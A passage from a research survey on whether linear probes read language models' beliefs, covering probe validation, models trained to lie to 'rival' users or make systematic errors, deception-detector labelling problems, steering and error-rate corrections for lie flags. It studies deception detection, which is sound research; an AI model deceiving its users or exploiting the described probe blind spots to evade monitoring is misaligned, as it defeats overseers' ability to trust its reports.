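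A probe that passes the three conflict tests may still rely on another cue. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied to the model's reply to "Did you lie?" scored near-perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 on the persona replies.

These tests also do not separate what the model believes from what is true. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as the answer it gives consistently as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and check this by sampling five answers. But they discarded every question the assistant answered incorrectly, to study knowledge that the model clearly had. Default belief and truth therefore agree throughout the persona dataset, so a probe with a perfect score could be reading either one.

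The choice of belief label can also change the direction a probe finds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe on truth and another on what people in a persona's historical era believed. The two directions were almost at right angles.

### When the true answer is also the expected one

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied a game in which the expected answer is always true in one setting and always false in another. The system prompt gives the value of a flag, either 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that a probe can't simply learn which letter the model will produce.

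| Flag | Prescribed answer to an ally | Prescribed answer to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a probe only on ally trials, the labels for "the flag is 1" and "the prescribed answer is 1" are identical, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Developers who want to detect deception can easily end up in this position, because they may have many examples of a model behaving honestly and none of it lying.

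Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it answered falsely on every rival trial, then tested whether linear probes at the final layer could decode the flag on held-out rival trials. Probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 across three training runs, while probes fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three.

Someone who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The second result shows that the flag's value was still decodable. The low score is what one would expect from a probe that had learned to predict the prescribed answer, and a short derivation makes the connection exact. On rival trials, let *s*₁ be the probe's score on a random trial with the flag at 1, and *s*₀ its score on a random trial with the flag at 0. With ties counted as half,

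AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

On these trials the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the flag is 0, so the positive and negative cases change places:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

The two lines add up to P(s₁ > s₀) + P(s₀ > s₁) + P(s₁ = s₀), which is 1. The labels are identical on ally trials, so a probe fitted there for truth is the same as one fitted for the prescribed answer. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is therefore an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, so it would hold for any model.

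Reversing the ally probe's scores would also rank rival trials almost perfectly, but it would get ally trials wrong. A probe that took a weighted sum of only the prescribed answer and the user's role could not fit both kinds of trial either, because the label depends on how the two combine, as in Bhandari and colleagues' four-combination task.

When two properties always coincide on ally trials, training a probe on those trials doesn't determine which property it will follow on rival trials. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B that always lied to rivals, the ally-trained probe's AUROC on rival trials was 0.056. In another version, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the flag's value, it was 0.815. The result also depends on the layer. Jayabahu plotted some models whose ally-trained probes failed at the final layer, and in those models the same kind of probe reached 1.000 at earlier layers.

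Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found a similar difference between layers in an earlier experiment, reported in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes usually detected the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

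In Jayabahu's comparison, the probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700 training examples and the ally probes had about 350, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data rather than from separating the labels. Fitting on both kinds of trial requires labelled examples of the model lying, which are unavailable for a model that nobody has caught lying. The prompt also states the flag's value, so the probe may be reading a copy of that value rather than anything the model worked out.

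To address this last problem, Jayabahu designed a version in which the model had to infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, probes fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated value could be decoded by layer 4. The delay suggests that the later probes did not simply read a copied token. However, no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, so the most striking result still applies only to values stated in the prompt.

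### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often compare probe scores across prompts or training stages to see whether a model's representation has changed. They can refit the probe in each condition, or fit it once and keep it frozen. A refitted probe's score can change because the activations changed or because the probe did.

Jayabahu compared both methods on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the weights fixed and varying the system prompt. The 15 prompts ranged from a hint that telling a rival the value might be unwise to a demand to lie every time. A probe fitted on one prompt and then frozen had AUROCs of 0.875 to 1.000 on the other 14. Refitting a probe on each prompt's ally trials gave AUROCs of 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, and the low values alone could suggest that some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth.

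The gap between the refitted and frozen probes was largest on one prompt. Both probes classified all of its held-out ally trials correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The activations were identical, so the difference came entirely from the probes. Perfect accuracy on held-out data therefore did not show how a probe would behave when the truth differed from the prescribed answer.

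Freezing a probe can also mislead. Jayabahu took probes fitted on both kinds of trial in the stated-value game and applied them to the version with queues. For one model the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although refitted probes reached 1.000. Refitting a probe tests whether the information can be decoded in the new condition, while keeping it frozen tests whether the information still lies along the old direction. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results.

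Frozen probes are especially useful for following a model through a conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe after a model's first answer and applied it again, unchanged, after the user replied. On Qwen2.5-7B, the readout moved with the answer the model kept. Refitting can't explain this movement, but whether it reflects a change of belief depends on what the probe originally learned to read.

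### Why trustworthy labels for belief are scarce

Conflict cases need separate labels for what is true and what the model believes. Researchers can look up whether Chicago is in Canada, but they have no comparable way to check whether a model believes it is. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this lack of labels is the main obstacle to building detectors of strategic deception. Their argument also applies to belief probes, because calling a statement deceptive requires knowing that the model believes something else.

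A misleading response may be a trained reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have no view about what Alice will think, much as an opossum plays dead without reasoning about its predator. Role-play is also ambiguous. In one honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if writing fiction. The reply would count as dishonest on the benchmark, though the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

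A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get it to drop this identity. Prompts from the honesty benchmark and an instruction to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same lasting effect. After the benchmark prompts, the model almost always identified as Gemini again when it was told "You can stop roleplaying now" and then asked to describe itself. Smith and colleagues infer that the plain statement had changed the model's beliefs about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was mistaken rather than dishonest.

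Such labelling mistakes can give the wrong probe a higher score. If a researcher's rule for labelling beliefs is wrong on a fifth of the test items, a perfect belief probe will score 80 percent, while a probe that has learned the rule will score 100.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the shortage of labels and conclude that none is enough alone.

| Proposed remedy | Main limitation |
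|---|---|
| Detect any statement that the model knows to be false, whatever its intent | Researchers still have to establish what the model knows |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | These labels miss any deception that the model does not write out |
| Train a chosen belief into the model | Researchers still have to check whether the model has adopted it |
| Study deception in realistic tasks | The behaviour has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there |
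| Train on simple cases and hope that the detector generalises | Testing this requires labelled examples of the harder cases |

A model's written reasoning is probably the most useful of these sources for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out a plan. It is less useful for ordinary truth probes, because a model can answer a question about Chicago without writing out any reasoning. Training a model to hold a belief gives researchers more control, but Slocum and colleagues found that this sometimes fails, particularly when the belief is implausible.

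Smith and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. An observer can usually assume an animal's goal, such as finding food, and infer from its actions where it thinks the food is. Researchers are much less certain of a language model's goals, so the same behaviour can fit many combinations of belief and goal. A model that only converses also takes no actions that could be compared with its words, so when it contradicts itself, an observer has no clear reason to treat either statement as its real belief.

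For this reason, Smith and colleagues see more promise in models that act as agents. If a model says a program works but then keeps searching for a bug, the search is evidence about its beliefs beyond what it reports. They also call for more work on how beliefs persist or change between contexts, since a conclusion about what a model believes in one conversation may be the wrong label for an activation recorded in another.

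## Does the readout behave like a belief, and does the model use it?

Researchers can test whether a probe's readout behaves as beliefs should, even without trustworthy labels for a model's individual beliefs. For example, a person's beliefs mostly fit together and affect what the person does. Herrmann and Levinstein turned such expectations into four requirements for a "belief-like" representation.

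| Requirement | What it asks | Main reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readout is mostly right about things the model should know | True beliefs should help to explain why the model performs well |
| Coherence | Readouts for logically related statements fit together | Otherwise nobody could say what the model believes |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading beliefs works across subjects | Researchers want to read beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves |
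| Use | The model relies on the representation when it decides what to write | Beliefs guide action |

All four criteria come in degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein set no minimum accuracy, and they require accuracy only on questions where the model should have true beliefs. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. A listener would start with statements about whether it is raining, which the speaker probably gets right, and leave monetary policy for later.

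The same accuracy score can therefore count for or against the claim that a probe reads beliefs. A large model has almost certainly learned that Paris is in France, so a probe that misclassifies more than a quarter of such statements does poorly on this requirement. For a disputed claim such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", researchers have no agreed answer to score the probe against. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model trained on bad evidence could have beliefs that are reasonable but false. Reasonableness is much harder to test, though.

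### Can a language model have beliefs at all?

Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, writes that some people find it almost obvious that models have beliefs, while others think the idea may be a category error. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's sceptical argument that a basic language model has no real knowledge because, fundamentally, it only predicts which words come next.

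Some argue that language models can't have beliefs because they are trained only to predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. This shows only that a model could have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that perhaps no representation in current models meets their requirements. If none does, they think it would not be very useful to describe the models as having beliefs.

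Another sceptical argument is that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things its words describe, so its words don't refer to anything. Herrmann and Levinstein set this argument aside because their requirements concern only whether a state tracks the truth and guides action.

Other philosophers hold that belief does not require an inner representation. Decision theory, for instance, infers a person's beliefs and desires from their choices. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. On this view, a model could have beliefs even if every probe failed, because only its behaviour matters.

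Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people's beliefs can be inferred from their choices, but see two reasons to look inside language models. A model has no clear preferences and can't collect on a bet, so its choices reveal little about its beliefs. Researchers can also read and edit all of its activations, which they can't do with a brain. The first reason is weaker for models that act as agents.

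### Turning coherence into tests

Suppose a probe gives statement A a probability p(A) of being true. Coherence then requires, at least approximately, that:

- a statement and its negation sum to one, so p(A) + p(not A) = 1
- "A and B" is no more probable than A or B alone, and no less probable than p(A) + p(B) − 1
- two statements with the same meaning get the same probability.

A researcher can run these tests without knowing whether A is true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "not even" should still sum to one. Here is a made-up set of readouts:

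| Statement | Probe's probability |
|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.90 |
| Paris is not in France | 0.25 |
| Proust was French | 0.70 |
| Paris is in France and Proust was French | 0.78 |
| Proust was French and Paris is in France | 0.66 |

The first two probabilities sum to 1.15 instead of 1. The probability of the joint statement should lie between 0.60 and 0.70, but the first version is 0.08 above that range, while the second is within it. The two versions mean the same thing, yet their probabilities differ by 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe still classifies all five statements correctly, so accuracy alone would not reveal any of these problems.

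Coherence alone is also too weak a test. A probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 passes all three tests. A probe that gives 1 − p wherever a good probe gives p passes the negation and paraphrase tests, but fails the conjunction test because reversing the probabilities makes "A and B" at least as probable as A.

The negation test can show what kind of errors a 72 percent probe makes. Suppose the probe labels 72 percent of statements and 72 percent of their negations correctly. If its errors on the two are independent, it will get exactly one right in 2 × 0.72 × 0.28, or 40 percent, of pairs, labeling both statements true or both false. If its errors came from the model's mistaken beliefs, an error on a statement would usually come with an error on its negation, so the probe would rarely give both the same label. Only this second pattern looks like belief, although the accuracy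 is the same in both cases.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, proposed a "contradiction index" for pairs of opposing statements. In its simplest form, if the probe gives the two statements probabilities *p* and *q*, then

contradiction index = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Probabilities of 0.85 and 0.88 give an index of 0.77, and 0.92 and 0.14 give 0.20. But the index mixes contradiction with uncertainty. A probe that gives both statements 0.5 is perfectly coherent but has an index of 0.5, so the sum *p* + *q* is a better test of coherence.

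Sadiekh and colleagues tested probes on 16 models, using pairs of harmful and harmless claims, mostly about social groups. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores fell in the models where the probes had separated the original pairs well, which suggests that these probes were responding to the negation rather than just to an extra word.

### Training a probe on coherence alone

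Burns and colleagues used coherence to train a probe without any truth labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record an activation for each version. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
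3. Find the weights and constant that minimise the average of the loss below.
4. For a new question, average p(Yes) and 1 − p(No), and answer "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No)]²

Here p(Yes) and p(No) are the probabilities the probe assigns to the two versions. The first term penalises pairs that don't sum to one. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything, which would give a loss of 0.25 per question. If p(Yes) is 0.8 and p(No) is 0.3, the loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and the averaged probability of "Yes" is 0.75.

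The loss stays the same if true and false are swapped, so training doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on the test set. This raises the expected score of random guessing to about 52 percent on 400 questions, so it explains little of their 71.2 percent average. They note that conjunctions could identify the correct assignment without labels, since a reversed probe fails the conjunction test.

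Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) object in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features besides belief minimize this loss. They prove this by taking any yes-or-no feature *h* of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, and coding it as 1 or 0. If a probe outputs p(Yes) = h and p(No) = 1 − h, its two probabilities sum to one and one of them is always zero. Both terms of the loss are therefore zero, the lowest possible value.

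A linear probe can't compute every such feature from the activations. The feature it finds depends on which ones are prominent there, and nothing in the loss favours knowledge. Step 2 removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, "Yes" versus "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method implicitly assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

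Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They asked the model whether film reviews were positive and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50 percent, while many of them identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

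In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the test item. It showed her classifying texts by topic, correctly except for texts about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes predicted the answer Alice would give, although they did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in the random values their training started from.

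Logistic regression, which trains on labelled data, avoided these failures and worked well in all of the experiments. But using labels brings back the problem of finding labels for what the model believes.

Adding more coherence tests to the loss would probably exclude features like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would isolate the model's own beliefs. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs are also fairly coherent. This argument is speculative, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may not track a character's beliefs at all. In the film-review experiment, a probe could have succeeded by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

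The coherence terms may also have contributed little to the original results. Farquhar and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which a method that ignores coherence and takes the direction along which the paired activations differ most was 97 to 98 percent as effective as the original.

### Removing the property from the activations

Coherence concerns only the readout. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and observe the output. One method removes the information. If *u* is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, then

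new activation = x − (u · x)u

has no component along *u*, so the probe gives every statement the same score. If the model used that direction to judge statements, its answers should get worse. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so researchers usually repeat the process until no linear probe beats the majority baseline.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed grammatical properties from BERT's final activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT was right about 94 percent of the time.

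| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority baseline | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Types of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
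| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In experiments by Elazar and colleagues, probes found the starts and ends of phrases with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, yet removing this information didn't hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal (a rank correlation of 0.085), though six cases are too few to measure a correlation well. Elazar and colleagues also cite Ravichander and colleagues' earlier finding that models encode linguistic properties even when the task doesn't require them. A truth probe could likewise decode information that the model doesn't use.

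The last column is a control for general damage. Removing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing the same number of random directions, so BERT probably used that information. The evidence that it used grammatical relations is much weaker, because the control removed 738 random directions from activations with 768 dimensions, leaving only 30.

Whether a property counts as unused can also depend on the task. In the experiment above, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7 percent before they removed any information. Removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 points for removing random directions, so BERT may have used this information slightly.

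*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that two newer methods removed the target property more completely than the original method and distorted the remaining activations less.

Even if removing a property's representation has no effect, the model may still use the property. It may represent the property elsewhere too, and normally inactive parts of the network can sometimes take over after the removal.

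### Swapping activations and steering

Researchers can also replace an activation with one from another input, as Marks and Tegmark did in their early experiment swapping activations between true and false statements. However, replacing the activations for "Chicago" with those for "Toronto" changes the city as well as the statement's truth, so a swap can show where relevant information is but not which property matters.

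Marks and Tegmark therefore used swaps to choose a location, then steered the model there by adding a probe's direction to the activations. They scaled the direction so that, according to the probe, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. Let *D* be the average probability of the answer TRUE minus that of FALSE. The effect of steering false statements is

effect = (D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

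If *D* is −0.50 for false statements, 0.50 for true ones and 0.27 for false ones after steering, the effect is 0.77 / 1.00, or 0.77. The table shows effects for difference-of-means probes in LLaMA-2-13B. All the test statements were translations from Spanish.

| Probe's training data | False statements steered towards true | True statements steered towards false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 |
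| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Directions learned from statements about cities and numbers changed the model's answers about Spanish words, which is good evidence that their effect extends beyond the subjects they were learned from. But adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate on translations and less effective at changing the model's answers, so accuracy again failed to predict how much the model uses a direction.

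The last row is harder to interpret because its probe classified truth worse than chance on some datasets, yet its direction steered false statements about as well as most of the truth directions. Truth and text probability had a correlation of 0.95 in these translation statements. Steering experiments therefore need statements where the two conflict, just as classification tests do.

The model also answered only TRUE or FALSE in this experiment, so steering might have changed only its tendency to give one of those answers. A belief should affect other behaviour too. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest asking a model whether to buy a $50 record player or a $75 one to save money. If steering "75 is bigger than 50" towards false makes the model recommend the $75 player, the direction affects its reasoning as well as its TRUE or FALSE answers.

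*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) shows why a steering experiment needs a random control. They gave Mistral-7B stories like the one about the barista and the oat milk, and steered it while it answered questions about what the main character believed.

| Direction added | Character's belief is true | Character's belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% correct | 33% correct |
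| Random | 97% | 33% |
| "The character believes the statement" | 96% | 30% |
| "The character believes the statement, and it is false" | 85% | 66% |

Some probes for the character's belief had over 80 percent accuracy, but steering the model along the corresponding direction helped no more than steering it along a random one. Steering along the combined direction doubled the model's accuracy on stories with a false belief. It also lowered accuracy on the other stories by 10 points, so some of the gain may come from making the model more likely to attribute false beliefs whatever the story.

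### How an unused direction can steer the output

Even a large, specific steering effect doesn't prove that a model normally uses the direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an intervention can activate a pathway that is usually dormant.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. A probe along the direction (1, 1) separates true from false statements perfectly because the first coordinate differs between them.

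Now replace the false statement's component along (1, 1) with the true statement's. The difference between the activations is (2, 0), and its component along that direction is (1, 1), so the new activation is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to 1, and the output changes with it. The direction therefore passes a probing test and an intervention test, although the model's normal output doesn't depend on whether the statement is true.

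Swapping the whole activation turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0). The second coordinate stays at zero, so the output doesn't change. Swapping only the part along (1, 1) is misleading because it raises the second coordinate, while the rest of the swap, along (1, −1), lowers it by the same amount.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves a general version of this result. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. On a benchmark called CausalGym, a popular method that learns which direction to swap scored a median of two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. Changing only the method's training objective, from producing a larger effect to matching the network's own effect, removed most of the excess.

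An ordinary truth probe is less exposed to this problem because it isn't trained to have a large effect on the output. But a researcher who tries many layers and steering strengths and reports the strongest result introduces some selection for a large effect. Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion mainly in the small neural network inside each layer, and they consider it less likely in the activations passed between layers, which most truth probes use.

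They also give an example of stronger evidence. In a task about names in a sentence, they found a direction that encoded a name's position, then traced how other parts of the model used it. For a truth direction, similar evidence would include showing that swapping the whole activation has a comparable effect and identifying which later components read the direction.

### Testing belief as a whole

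*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements, using linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Training on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across domains. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads.

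Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support attributing beliefs to models under some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by the role it plays. Better steering results would not persuade someone who thinks belief requires contact with the world. Even for a functionalist, moderate coherence leaves some doubt about which belief a probe is reading when it gives different answers to equivalent statements.

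*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines beliefs as representations that arise in response to a prompt and guide what the model does, and it uses no truth labels. In its experiments, two answers compete. For example, a prompt might claim that the capital of France is New York and then ask for France's capital.

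The researchers insert activations from the model's reasoning into a separate prompt, rather than using a linear probe, and check whether the model then writes "Paris" or "New York". An answer's "dominance" is the share of activations that produce it. The table shows the median dominance of the model's original answer minus that of the false alternative.

| Prompt | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
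| Question only | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentions the false answer neutrally | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Asserts the false answer | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| Attributes it to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Attributes it to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Tells the model to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| Tells the model to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The measure rose more for the false answer when its source was reliable than when it was unreliable, as a belief should. But telling the model whom to trust had a larger effect than the source's reliability, especially in Gemma. An instruction to defer to the user is not evidence about the capital of France, so the measure may partly track the answer the model is about to give.

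To test whether the model uses the readout, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added an activation that encoded the losing answer at regular intervals during the model's reasoning. The output moved towards that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 percent of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer. An intervention that pushed the output in a random direction would move it towards that answer half the time. These figures include any shift in the relative scores of the two answers, however small, so they don't show how often the model changed its final answer.

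## How accurate must a probe be for each use of its readout?

Researchers usually score a probe against the truth, so a probe that correctly reads the model's beliefs is marked wrong wherever the model is mistaken. The score therefore depends on the model's knowledge as well as on the probe, and how high it must be depends on what the readout is for.

### How the model's knowledge limits the score

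Let *k* be the share of statements on which the model's belief is correct, and *r* the share on which the probe reads that belief correctly. The probe's classification matches the truth when the model is right and the probe reads it correctly, and also when the model is wrong and the probe misreads it. If the two kinds of error are independent,

score = kr + (1 − k)(1 − r)

Very different models and probes can produce a score of 74 percent:

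| Beliefs that are correct, *k* | Beliefs that the probe reads correctly, *r* |
|---|---|
| 74% | 100% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 100% | 74% |

The formula assumes that the probe misreads correct and mistaken beliefs equally often. This fails if the model is more often wrong and harder to read on difficult questions. Suppose *k* is 80 percent, and the probe correctly reads 95 percent of the correct beliefs but only 70 percent of the mistaken ones. Then *r* is still 90 percent, but the score is 82 percent instead of the 74 percent the formula predicts, because misreading a mistaken belief gives the right answer. The assumption can also fail if the probe reads "true" beliefs better than "false" ones and the model's mistakes are mostly of one kind. Without an assumption about how the probe's errors overlap with the model's, a score of 74 percent and a *k* of 80 percent are compatible with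 any *r* from 54 to 94 percent.

A researcher can narrow the range by testing only items that the model knows. If *k* is at least 98 percent on those items, the formula gives an *r* of 74 to 75 percent for a score of 74 percent. Tyagi and Heimersheim filtered their data this way. They kept an email only if the model preferred the correct answer when asked whether the email was spam, and an honesty question only if the model answered it correctly under neutral prompts. They note that the email rule is permissive because it keeps cases on which the model is almost undecided, and they suggest requiring a clear preference.

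One correct answer is also weak evidence of knowledge. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that were reworded without changing their meaning. On some benchmarks, some models gave conflicting answers to up to 47 percent of the questions. A stricter filter would keep only the questions that a model answers correctly in every wording.

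Filtering may make the measured *r* higher than it would be for other statements, because a probe may read firm beliefs about familiar facts better than uncertain ones. It also removes the cases where the model's belief conflicts with the truth, and those cases could show whether the probe tracks belief or truth. Finally, it assumes that the model's answers match its beliefs, which is as uncertain here as it is for self-judgement labels.

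### Single statements and rare targets

The table shows what a given accuracy means for three uses when the probe is equally accurate on both classes. The last column applies when the user also knows the probe's error rates exactly.

| Accuracy on each class | Errors per 100 single statements | Alarms that are right, if 5% of cases are targets | Factor by which correcting a group rate widens its margin of error |
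|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 28 | 12% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 20 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 32% | 1.3 |
| 95% | 5 | 50% | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 84% | 1.0 |

A user who needs a verdict on a single statement needs the most accurate probe, because errors can't average out as they can over many statements. At 72 percent accuracy, the probe gets 28 of every 100 such verdicts wrong.

Rare targets, such as a model's occasional lies, are harder still to detect reliably. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are lies, and the probe has a sensitivity of 72 percent (the share of lies it flags) and a specificity of 72 percent (the share of honest replies it does not flag). It flags 36 lies and misses 14, but it also flags 266 honest replies, so only 36 of the 302 flagged replies, about 12 percent, are lies.

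Such a probe could still help people choose which replies to check. Reading the 302 flagged replies would uncover 36 lies, while reading 302 random ones would uncover about 15. Checking flagged replies is worthwhile if catching one lie justifies making about seven needless checks. But accusing the model of lying because a reply was flagged would usually be a mistake.

When a probe is used to detect something rare, a low false-alarm rate matters more than high accuracy. Suppose a probe with 72 percent accuracy has normally distributed scores, and its threshold is set to flag only 1 percent of honest replies. It would catch 12 percent of the lies, and if about 5 percent of replies were lies, 39 percent of its alarms would be correct. The share of lies caught does not depend on how common lies are, but the share of correct alarms does, so a user has to recalculate it for the expected frequency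 of lies.

### Correcting the rate in a group

Often a researcher needs only the rate of something in a group, such as the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Individual errors then matter less, because a known error rate can be subtracted. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from 1978 to language models that grade answers, and it works equally well for probes:

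corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a probe with 72 percent sensitivity and specificity classifies 40 percent of answers as wrong, the corrected rate of wrong answers is 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27 percent. The observed rate is too high because most answers are correct and the probe misclassifies 28 percent of those as wrong.

Dividing by 0.44 also more than doubles the random error. With 1,000 answers, the observed 40 percent has a margin of error of 3 points, and the corrected 27 percent has a margin of 7. The 7-point margin assumes that the probe's error rates are known exactly. If the researcher estimates them from 200 correct and 200 wrong answers, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a margin of about 13 points. Labelling 400 random answers from the group by hand would give a margin of 4 points. Correcting a weak probe's readout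 is therefore useful mainly when the researcher can't label answers from the group or can reuse the error rates for many groups.

Too few labels can make the correction meaningless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one dataset was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The error rates must also hold for the new group. In the example above, if the true specificity there were 65 percent rather than 72, the corrected rate would be 14 percent instead of 27. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same problem when a researcher uses one set of error rates to compare two models. Fiedler measured sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. For one judge of biology answers, it was 0.09 on answers from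 Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order. Truth probes face the same risk, since their error rates can change with the topic, the style and the model.

### Averaging several readings

Another way to use a weak probe is to take several readings and follow the majority. If each of five readings is right 72 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right in

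0.72⁵ + 5 × 0.72⁴ × 0.28 + 10 × 0.72³ × 0.28² = 0.86

or 86 percent of cases. But errors are rarely independent. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies stock predictions by three language models, uses a simple model of shared error in which some items are harder than others for every voter. The table extends that model to five readings, and gives their effective sample size, calculated as for statements from one template.

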